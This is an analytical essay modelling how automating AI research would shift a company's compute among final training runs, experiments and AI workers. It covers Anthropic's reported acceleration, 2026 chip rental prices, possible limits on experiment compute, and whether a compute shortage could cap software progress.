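The model below is illustrative. It shows how these forces interact and doesn't describe any real company's budget.

Suppose a company has a fixed amount of development compute and divides it between a final training run, T, and experiments, X. It wants its next model to have as much effective compute as possible. In logarithms, training compute and software efficiency add up, so the company maximises

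ln T + G

where G is the natural logarithm of the factor by which software efficiency improves over the planning period. If efficiency triples, G is ln 3, or about 1.1. With the weights that Greenblatt suggests for Redwood Research,

G = k × labour^0.55 × X^0.45

where k is a constant. An extra unit of compute adds 1/T to the total if it goes to the final run and 0.45 × G/X if it goes to experiments. At the best split these are equal, which gives

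X/T = 0.45 × G

If the company expects software efficiency to triple, X/T is about 0.49, so a third of the compute goes to experiments and two thirds to the final run. If automation makes G three times as large, efficiency improves 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3) over the same period. X/T then rises to about 1.48, and experiments get 60 percent of the compute.

This calculation measures G after the company has moved its chips, which accounts for some of the increase. Giving experiments 1.8 times as much compute makes G 1.3 times as large. AI has to supply the remaining factor of 2.3, which requires a labour uplift of about 4.5. If AI could instead triple G before the company moved any chips, which would require an uplift of 7.4, experiments would end up with 67 percent of the compute and G would be 4.1 times its original size.

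The answer also depends on the weight on compute, for which Greenblatt finds a range of 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. If G triples, experiments get half of the compute at a weight of 0.3 and 70 percent at a weight of 0.7.

The model predicts the direction of the shift better than the level. It predicts that experiments should get about half of the compute if software efficiency improves tenfold. But final runs reportedly took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The model would justify that split only if efficiency improved almost 500 million times (G = 20). The mismatch probably arises because the model counts the benefit of a better recipe only once, though the recipe can improve later AI models as well as the one produced by the final run. Companies also run experiments to make sure that an expensive final run won't fail.

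If final runs take so little compute, automation can't move much of it to experiments. Cancelling the final run would give experiments 11 percent more compute, which would speed up software progress by only 5 percent. The more important choice at such a company would be how to divide compute between experiments and AI workers.

### AI workers need chips too

So far the model has treated AI labour as free. Suppose instead that AI does all the research, and that the amount of labour is proportional to the AI-worker compute, W. The best split then satisfies

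X/T = 0.45 × G and W/T = 0.55 × G

so the company should spend about 1.2 units of compute on AI workers for every unit it spends on experiments (0.55/0.45). The table compares the three cases.

| Who does the research | Improvement in software efficiency | Final training | Experiments | AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3-fold | 67% | 33% | none |
| People helped by AI that uses almost no compute | 27-fold | 40% | 60% | almost none |
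| AI alone | 27-fold | 23% | 35% | 42% |

Between the first row and the last, final training's share falls by 44 percentage points, and nearly all of that goes to AI workers. Experiments end with about the same share they had before automation. At a company that already uses 90 percent of its development compute for experiments, full automation could even reduce experiment compute. If final training kept the other 10 percent and the company split the rest between AI workers and experiments in a ratio of 1.2 to 1, AI workers would take about 50 percent and experiments would fall to about 40 percent.

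The ratio of 1.2 is only as reliable as the weights used to calculate it. It would be 2.3 with weights of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on compute, and 0.4 with those weights reversed. It is also probably too high if the company uses extra chips to run more copies of an AI, because making each copy think faster would help more. Applying the exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 that Greenblatt and Lifland used for growing workforces lowers the ratio to about 0.9 and 0.4, respectively.

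Until AI can do all of the research, the amount of AI labour a company can use depends on how many tasks the AI can handle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks that can't easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and the company assigns people and AI sensibly, AI labour adds to human labour one for one until it reaches

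α/(1 − α) × human labour

When AI can do half of the tasks, a company can make full use of as much AI labour as it has human labour. At 75 percent it can use three times as much, and at 99 percent, 99 times as much. Beyond these ratios, additional AI workers help less and less because people still have to finish the remaining tasks. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect extra compute for running AI to lose value if it outgrows the supply of people to do what the AI can't, such as exercising research taste.

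The demand for AI-worker compute could therefore grow very quickly near the end of automation. In Tadepalli's formula, going from 75 to 99 percent of tasks multiplies the useful amount of AI labour by 33. The number of chips would grow by less if AI workers became cheaper to run over the same period. (Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves the split between compute's different roles to future research.)

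### If one input can't replace the other

So far the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute has been 1. The next table tries other values in two separate calculations.

The middle column uses the two-way split again, with a third of the compute going to experiments at first. Labour then becomes ten times as plentiful without using any chips. The last column is for a company whose AI does all the research. The company starts with 1.2 units of compute for AI workers per unit for experiments, and its AI workers then come to need a tenth as much compute to run.

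| Elasticity of substitution | Experiments' share after labour grows tenfold | AI-worker compute per unit of experiments after AI workers become ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.4 |
| 0.83 | 73% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 61% | 12 |

In all four cases, plentiful labour moves compute from the final run to experiments. The shift is largest when labour and experiments are complements, because a company with more ideas than it can test gains a lot from each extra test. It is smaller when they are substitutes, because AI can replace some experiments, for instance by predicting which ideas will fail. With perfect substitutes, experiments would keep their original third of the compute however much labour the company had.

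The elasticity has a much larger effect on AI-worker compute. When each AI worker needs a tenth as many chips, the company's response depends on whether AI labour and experiment compute are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, the company needs fewer chips to supply all the labour its experiments can use, so it can move some of those chips to experiments. If they are substitutes, it uses far more AI labour and moves chips from experiments to run it. At an elasticity of 1, the two effects cancel, and the company runs ten times as many AI workers on the same share of its chips.

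Someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck should therefore expect AI workers to take a large share of compute only while each worker needs a lot of compute to run. If a company kept adding AI workers as they came to need less compute, it would be acting as if AI labour could replace experiments fairly well, unless it was using them for something else.

### Why final runs would stay large

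In the model, the final training run never shrinks to zero, because halving its compute always halves the company's effective compute. Two features of real AI development strengthen the case for large runs.

Some improvements help more in larger training runs, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the total gain in efficiency since the LSTM is more than 20,000-fold for training runs of 10^23 operations. Most of that gain came from these two changes. But the experiments behind the estimate stopped at 10^18 operations, so it depends on extrapolating across a factor of 100,000.

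Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The new recipe is about 3.3 times as efficient as the old one at the larger size, but only 2.5 times at the smaller size. Tripling training compute therefore raises efficiency by a third, on top of its direct effect. If we add this to the small model of the compute split, the experiments' share after automation falls from 60 to 54 percent. It would fall to 51 percent if the new recipe's advantage grew with scale as fast as researchers measured for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

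These adjustments are small compared with the rise from 33 to 60 percent. Davidson likewise concludes that scale-dependent improvements would probably slow an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips only slightly. Such improvements could change the kind of experiments a company runs more than the total compute it spends on them. If the company can't tell from small tests which ideas will work in a large model, it has to run fewer and larger tests, some of which will look much like final training runs.

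A company also has to train a model before it can benefit from most improvements to its training recipe. If its AI workers find a way to double training efficiency when a final run is already a week old, the model in training may benefit little, and the workers themselves won't become more capable until the company trains their replacements. AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in its 2026 second-quarter update by explicitly simulating the leading company's training run. In the model's forecasts, this made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

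A company that moved nearly all its chips to experiments would therefore accumulate good ideas but have no model that used them. Some improvements, such as software that runs an existing model more efficiently, don't require a new final run. These could help the AI workers immediately, but they wouldn't make them more capable.

### Why final runs might get shorter

Fast progress also means that the recipe in a long run is out of date by the time the run ends. To see how this affects the best length, suppose a company uses a fixed number of chips for its final run and can't change the recipe after it starts. If the run lasts t years and software efficiency grows at a continuous rate of g a year, the effective compute of a model released on a given date is proportional to

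t × e^(−g × t)

A longer training run uses more compute, but it also has to start earlier, with a worse recipe. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the natural log of the factor by which software efficiency grows each year. If efficiency triples every year, g is 1.1 and the run should last about 11 months. If it grows tenfold a year, the run should last about 5 months, and if it grows 27-fold, about 3.6 months.

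With a training run of the best length, the recipe on release day is 2.7 times less efficient than the newest one, however fast software is improving. A shorter run would use a more up-to-date recipe, but it would lose more compute than it gained in efficiency. But a company that stuck to 11-month runs while software improved 27-fold a year would release a model with about 2.5 times less effective compute than one trained for 3.6 months on the same chips.

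Shorter runs don't necessarily free any chips for experiments. Three 3.6-month runs done back to back use about as much compute as one 11-month run on the same number of chips, but the company releases three models instead of one. It might also use more chips for each run to keep the compute per run from falling, although the work is harder to divide among more chips. The argument therefore bears more on how often a company should train a new model than on how it should split its compute. It is also weaker if the company can improve the recipe partway through a run, for example by changing the later stages of training.

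Forethought considers whether the time needed to train new AI systems could be a bottleneck in an intelligence explosion. In the formula, training time shrinks as progress speeds up, so each run gets less compute unless the company adds chips.

### Did Anthropic's acceleration come from AI or from compute?

If automation makes experiments more valuable, companies whose researchers have sped up should already be running more experiments. In a November 2026 post, Tadepalli applies this reasoning to METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers faster, the company had a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute in proportion, and the added compute would then explain some of the acceleration.

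The proportion follows from the same weights if each unit of experiment compute (X) costs the same however much the company uses. The benefit of an extra unit is proportional to (labour/X)^0.55, so if AI multiplies labour by K, the benefit exceeds the cost until the company has multiplied X by K as well. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with labour contributing 55 percent of the increase (measured in logarithms) and compute 45 percent. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result as 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for compute. The other 20 points are the part of the acceleration that METR did not attribute to AI.

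Several remarks by Anthropic's staff in METR's assessment fit this account. One said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Another gave "claudification" as the reason for trying many more experiments at once. A third reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These remarks are good evidence that AI increased the demand for experiments, but they don't show how much extra compute Anthropic supplied, since someone with ten times as many ideas and no extra chips might also report a compute bottleneck.

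METR's public findings don't settle the question. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that experiment compute could still have grown faster. Anthropic could have put its extra chips into experiments without making training compute grow any faster. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, because Anthropic can add more. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

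### What if extra compute is expensive or slow to arrive?

Tadepalli recognises that a constant cost is unrealistic. To get more experiment compute, Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and from customers, and both become more costly the more it takes. If compute grows more slowly than labour, AI deserves a larger part of the credit. Let θ (theta) be the percentage by which the company expands experiment compute for each 1 percent of labour uplift. Then

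AI's share = 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45 × θ)

AI's share is 55 percent when θ is 1 and reaches 80 percent only when θ is about 0.3. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for this to happen. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75 percent even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling, because the company loses more by letting compute fall behind.

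The formula divides only the part of the acceleration that comes from AI labour and experiment compute. If other causes still account for 20 percent of the acceleration, an AI share of 80 percent of the rest would be 64 percent of the total, rather than METR's 80 percent.

A fixed budget is an extreme case of rising cost. In the small model at the start of this section, which has a fixed budget, tripling G took 4.5 times the labour but only 1.8 times the experiment compute, because every extra chip for experiments came out of the final run. AI's share is then 76 percent, or about 61 of METR's 80 points. Anthropic's budget was growing fast, so the right figure on these weights is probably between 44 and 61 points, if Anthropic divided its compute sensibly.

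Anthropic could have been slow to adjust how it divides its compute. But AI's share would reach 80 percent only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because he expects AI companies to review every month how they divide their compute. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gives his view some support. It describes software that lets Anthropic move chips between developing models, speeding up its own work and serving customers. But buying chips takes much longer than moving them, and large purchases have to be arranged well ahead.

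METR's 80 percent would also be more accurate if labour mattered much more than Greenblatt assumes. Tadepalli considers a weight of 0.9 on labour and rejects it as too extreme. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, each input's weight should equal its share of the budget. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, staff accounted for only about a quarter of research costs at MiniMax and Z.ai. With a weight of 0.25 on labour, AI would account for only 20 of the 80 points.

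A weight of 0.25 on labour is probably too low. A company that can't find enough good researchers at any reasonable salary will spend less on them than their contribution would justify, so its budget understates the weight on labour. But a shortage of researchers can't easily explain a weight as high as 0.9.

The main weakness in Tadepalli's case is that he infers how much experiment compute Anthropic should have added, not how much it did add. Experiment compute was already growing before AI helped much, so only growth beyond that earlier trend can explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total bill did grow faster than its usual fourfold a year, but nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase went to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of research spending that goes to each input, including experiments and AI workers. A few years of such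 figures from Anthropic would largely settle the dispute.

### Should AI get the credit for the compute?

Tadepalli's charitable reading of METR's figure is that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra experiment compute because that compute became useful only once AI could supply enough ideas and code to use it.

Whether it is reasonable to split the credit 55 to 45 between AI and compute depends on what we want the figure for. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive and the company responds by using four times as much compute for experiments, so software progress is four times as fast. It would be 2.1 times as fast with only the AI and 1.9 times as fast with only the extra compute. So of the total increase of 3, AI alone would provide 1.1 and compute alone 0.9, and the remaining 1.0 requires both. The 55 to 45 split is a convention for dividing this joint part.

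To estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, it makes sense to credit AI with the extra compute that the company bought or moved because of AI. Some of Anthropic's compute growth surely had other causes. It had signed long-term contracts and had more revenue to spend, and it would have put some of those chips into experiments anyway. Progress from that portion should be credited to compute, however we treat the rest.

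Crediting AI workers with progress that comes from extra compute gives a misleading measure of their capability. Cotra's initial estimate that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9 assumes no extra compute. If compute grew in step with labour, an uplift of 2.5, Kwa's estimate for AI coding at Anthropic in the spring, would be enough. Software progress would be 2.5 times as fast, and if software accounts for two thirds of overall progress, the total would be 2.0 times as fast (two thirds of 2.5, plus one third), compared with 1.4 times without the extra compute.

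Tadepalli's argument can therefore explain how Anthropic's progress could have doubled even though estimates based on researchers' work were too low to account for it. The argument requires that experiment compute was 2.5 times what it would otherwise have been, which nobody outside Anthropic can confirm. If it is right, the doubling is weaker evidence of near-complete automation than Cotra's calculation suggests.

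The distinction matters less for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution. A 44 percent contribution could well qualify, especially if AI also led to much of the extra compute.

Experiment compute matters to a government that wants to slow AI progress, even if AI deserves all the credit for that progress. Tadepalli argues that a large role for experiment compute strengthens the case for regulations that restrict it. In the example with fourfold labour, capping experiment compute at its old level would slow software progress from 4 times to 2.1 times the original rate without restricting the AI workers. The cap would have to cover either experiments or all development compute, because a company limited only on final runs could move those chips into experiments.

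## Would automation make compute more valuable?

An AI company can value compute by what one more chip would add. Automation gives the company more ideas to test on each chip and also lets it use the chip to run an AI that does the research.

### More ideas for each chip to test

Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, the software progress that an extra experiment chip adds is proportional to the square root of labour per chip. If AI multiplies labour by ten and the number of chips stays the same, an extra chip adds 3.2 times as much progress as before. The table gives the same comparison for other elasticities of substitution between labour and experiment compute.

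| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.1 | 5.5 | no limit |

Below an elasticity of 1, even unlimited labour can raise the value of a chip only so far.

A chip's monetary value also depends on what faster progress is worth to the company, which outsiders can't observe. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to learn more about the inputs, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both.

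### The price of an AI researcher

Renting a B200, one of Nvidia's recent AI chips, cost $9.07 an hour in late November 2026, according to Ornn, a firm that tracks actual rental deals (cited in SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). Suppose a server with eight B200s produces 400 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It can then run eight AI workers at 50 tokens a second each, so each worker takes up one chip and costs $9.07 an hour.

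The assumed speed is reasonable for a leading model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on such models. If the world's stock of AI chips triples in both 2026 and 2027, as it did in 2025, each agent would need very roughly 0.5 to 2.5 B200s.

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). For 2,000 hours of work, that is $175 an hour. The AI is cheaper than the person as long as the hourly price of a chip stays below

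break-even price = researcher's hourly pay × AI's relative output / chips per AI worker

Relative output is the amount of useful research the AI does in an hour, divided by the amount the researcher does. If the AI matches the researcher and needs one chip, the price of a chip could rise 19-fold, to $175 an hour, before the researcher was cheaper. The break-even price is much lower if the AI is less capable or needs more chips.

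| AI's relative output | Chips per AI worker | Cost of one researcher-hour of work | Break-even chip price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $9 | $175 |
| 0.25 | 1 | $36 | $44 |
| 1 | 8 | $73 | $22 |
| 0.25 | 8 | $290 | $5 |

In the last row, the person is already cheaper. Current AI still falls short of a relative output of 1 on some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The comparison leaves out benefits and office space, which would raise the cost of the person, and the time people spend checking the AI's work, which would raise the cost of the chip.

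The break-even price is not a forecast of what chips will cost, because a company would pay $175 an hour only for its first few AI workers. Each further worker adds less. Suppose the first is worth $175 an hour, experiment compute is fixed, labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and the power for growing workforces is 0.7. Another worker is then worth only $42 an hour once the workforce is ten times its original size. At about 120 times its original size, another worker is worth only the $9.07 an hour it costs to rent the chip, so the company would stop adding workers. With a power of 0.3, it would stop at about 35 times.

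Chip prices could stay far below researchers' pay even after AI could fully replace researchers, if there were enough chips. If a company also had more compute for experiments, its extra AI workers would be worth more, and it would bid for more chips to run them.

### When capability gets cheaper

Better software puts downward pressure on the value of compute by reducing the amount needed for a given task. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

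The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from tasks needing less compute.

Reducing the compute an AI worker needs can make each chip more valuable. If the AI worker in the example came to need only a thirteenth of a chip, each chip could do the work of 13 junior researchers, and the break-even price would rise from $175 to about $2,300. But the company would need only a thirteenth as many chips for the same amount of work, so its total demand for chips would depend on how much more work it wants when the work costs less.

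Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, η (eta), the percentage by which purchases grow when the price falls by 1 percent. If the compute needed per task falls by a factor of f and prices fall with it, total compute use changes by a factor of

f^(η − 1)

With a 13-fold fall, compute use drops to 28 percent of its old level if η is 0.5, stays the same if η is 1, and grows 3.6-fold if η is 1.5. The last case is the Jevons paradox, named after economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

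Demand responds little to price when the amount of work is fixed. A firm that wants its manuals translated once won't order more translation when the price falls. Research is probably different, because a company can nearly always find more ideas to try. In the example of the growing AI workforce, η is about 1.6 with a power of 0.7 and 1.2 with a power of 0.3. If the compute each worker needs fell 13-fold, the company would use 5 times as many chips for AI workers in the first case and 1.7 times as many in the second. But η can fall below 1 if labour and experiments are strong complements and experiments run short.

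AI with better research taste might also need fewer experiments. Suppose it learns as much from one experiment as people learn from two. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and no change in the amount of labour, an extra experiment chip would become about 11 percent less valuable, because labour would become the scarcer input. If labour were already ten times as plentiful, the same improvement in taste would make the chip 1.7 times as valuable. Automation would probably both improve taste and add labour, so I expect better taste to raise the value of experiment compute more often than it lowers it.

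### What chips cost in 2026

Chip rental prices rose steeply in 2026, while the price of a given level of AI performance fell. The table gives Ornn's hourly prices for the B200 and the older H200, as reported by Tunguz (*GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, 2026), 정 (*AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026), and SpaceX资讯.

| Date in 2026 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 |
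| Late April | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 7 September | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Peak in early November | about $7.80 | about $9.90 |
| Late November | $6.53 | $9.07 |

Even the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, became 22 percent more expensive to rent in the month to 7 September. Older chips usually lose value when better ones appear, but companies that couldn't get enough new chips were renting old ones. Measures of the price differ, though. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

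The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract also rose, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis reported by GMT8 Press. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis attributes the surge in demand to the popularity of Claude's coding tools, wider use of openly available models, and spending by AI companies that had recently raised money.

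Much of this demand came from customers, so the higher rents are good evidence that AI agents make chips more valuable but weak evidence about the value of experiments. Agents were also becoming more important in research. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share must therefore have started at 1 percent or less.

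In late November, the market weakened. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut the price of small clusters of Blackwell chips (the B200's generation) from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX then offered to new tenants for about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market price. This doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic wanted less compute, since it had already planned to replace expensive short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts.

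Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that only deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper and some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Musk has an interest in high rents. If he is right, though, the shortage has eased for small jobs but not for training runs that need many closely linked chips.

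### What limits the supply?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in spring 2026 that the company was passing up some projects for lack of compute. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, as Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports. The data centre has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, so Anthropic is paying up to $5.70 an hour for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the one-year contract price in March. (The true rate is lower if the payment also covers some chips in a second data centre.)

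Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle to adding compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion in loans to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover much of any loss on $30 billion of the loans. Most of that $30 billion pays 5.75 percent interest, while the loans without Broadcom's support pay 8.5 percent. Investors were willing to rely on Anthropic's payments alone, but at a higher interest rate. Suitable sites may be harder to find than loans, because a data centre needs permits and a large power connection. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

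AI companies can also outbid other users for existing chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other workloads.

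OpenAI and Anthropic could run out of room to increase their share of the world's compute within a few years. If they start with 20 percent and their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. If automation made chips valuable enough to them that their compute grew sixfold a year, they would reach that share in two years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, and a greater willingness to pay would mostly raise chip prices until manufacturers could expand. Epoch AI calculates that continued fourfold growth would then require the world's spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

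### Who would gain?

Higher chip prices benefit companies that make chips or rent them out, as well as AI companies that have locked in a lower price. A company that signed a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 in October 2025 was paying about half the hourly market rate by the following September. Universities and small AI companies that rent by the hour would have to pay more or do less. Researchers could gain at first, because the tasks AI can't do become more valuable when it does the others well. Once AI could do the whole job, the cost of AI labour would limit what companies would pay people.

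Automation could also make a lead in compute more valuable. Imagine two companies with equally good staff, one of which has ten times as much compute for experiments. With Greenblatt's weights, that company improves its software 2.8 times as fast as the other. If both companies automate their research and the one with more compute also has ten times as much for AI workers, its lead in compute gives it a lead in labour too, and its software improves about 6.8 times as fast (using the power of 0.7 for larger workforces).

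The calculation assumes that the companies learn nothing from each other. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference with better software. The smaller companies could find better methods themselves, but the leaders can test more ideas, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. They could also copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can copy theirs too, and a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders would move further ahead.

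Distillation helps poorer companies most, because they can train their models on the outputs of models they couldn't afford to develop. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap by several times but doesn't close it. Distillation works less well for very small models. A distilled model with 32 billion active parameters (the numbers it uses for each token) scored 62 percent on GPQA, compared with 72 percent for the model it learned from, but a version with 1.5 billion scored only 34 percent. Leading companies could also keep their best models for internal use, so that competitors can't distill them.

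Existing capabilities still spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Software progress can therefore make last year's AI cheap for everyone while the companies with the most compute keep their lead. A year's lag would also matter much more if automation doubled or tripled the pace of progress.

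### Limiting experiments instead of final runs

Tadepalli's case for restricting experiment compute is stronger if experiments are the scarce input. Suppose software efficiency grows tenfold a year, and labour and experiment compute have equal weights. A rule that halves the compute in every final run also halves the effective compute of each new model, but this loss doesn't grow over time. A rule that halves experiment compute reduces the growth in software efficiency from tenfold to 5.1-fold a year. Effective compute is then about half of what it would have been after one year, a quarter after two years and an eighth after three. (In practice the gap would widen more slowly, because slower research also uses up the easy ideas more slowly.)

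But a company could easily offset a limit on experiments alone for a while. If it uses 90 percent of its development compute for experiments and has to halve that amount, it could move the freed chips to its final training run, making that run 5.5 times as large. This would make up for the slower software progress for about two and a half years. A limit on all development compute would prevent this, and regulators would not have to decide which runs count as experiments.

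*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers some support for the idea that broad limits would work. It studies the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, compute also drives progress in algorithms, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length.

Such limits would slow software progress less if AI labour could replace experiments. A company short of chips could have its AI workers design smaller tests or learn more from old results. Suppose automation has made labour ten times as plentiful and the government then halves experiment compute. Software progress slows by 48 percent if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, by 29 percent if it is 1 and by only 14 percent if it is 2. A shortage also gives companies a reason to look for methods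 that save compute. Epoch AI thinks this may lead companies with little compute to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, and mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek's innovations as examples of what such companies can find.

A rule that covered only the leading companies' own chips would leave them free to pay someone else to run small experiments. These experiments don't need a large cluster, and more than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five largest developers at the end of 2025.

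## Could a shortage of compute for experiments stop the acceleration?

Chips could limit AI progress even if no government restricted them. Researchers have to test most ideas by training models, so a company with a million automated AI researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could stop wasting compute on badly planned experiments, but after that, adding more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. Progress would then slow, because good ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last.

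*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* contains the strongest version of this objection. In its main equation, the speed of algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and on how hard new ideas have become to find. The equation leaves out labour, so even unlimited AI researchers couldn't speed up that progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the rest of their model. In a milder version of the objection, more labour helps, but only up to a ceiling.

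### How low is the ceiling?

The ceiling comes from the constant-elasticity formula:

speed of software progress = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Keep experiment compute (E) at today's level of 1 and let labour (L) grow. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L rises, so the labour term disappears and leaves

maximum speed = a^(1/ρ)

With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, the maximum speed is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. The maximum falls quickly as ρ becomes more negative. The table also shows how much labour it would take to get halfway to the maximum.

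| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed | Labour needed for half the maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 280 billion times today's |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 2.5 million times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 14,000 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 | 17 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | today's labour |

At ρ = −0.4, a company would hit the ceiling almost as soon as it automated research. A 900-fold increase in labour would make progress 4.8 times as fast, and no amount of additional labour could make it 6 times as fast. At ρ = −0.2, the same increase would make progress about 10 times as fast, and more labour could still triple that speed.

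The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. With ρ still at −0.2, the ceiling is 412 if that weight is 0.3, but only 6 if it is 0.7. Greenblatt finds both weights somewhat plausible, so even if we knew ρ exactly, we couldn't tell whether the ceiling was low or high.

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ from other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. One of these estimates comes from Oberfield and Raval (2014), who put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that an elasticity this low would end a software intelligence explosion before software efficiency had improved tenfold, but it also said it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

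### What AI companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one from the way AI companies respond to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The size of the response depends on how easily compute can replace labour:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

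Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using ten times as much compute per employee, σ is 1. A larger response means a higher σ.

The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using the basic formula, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes and there would be no ceiling.

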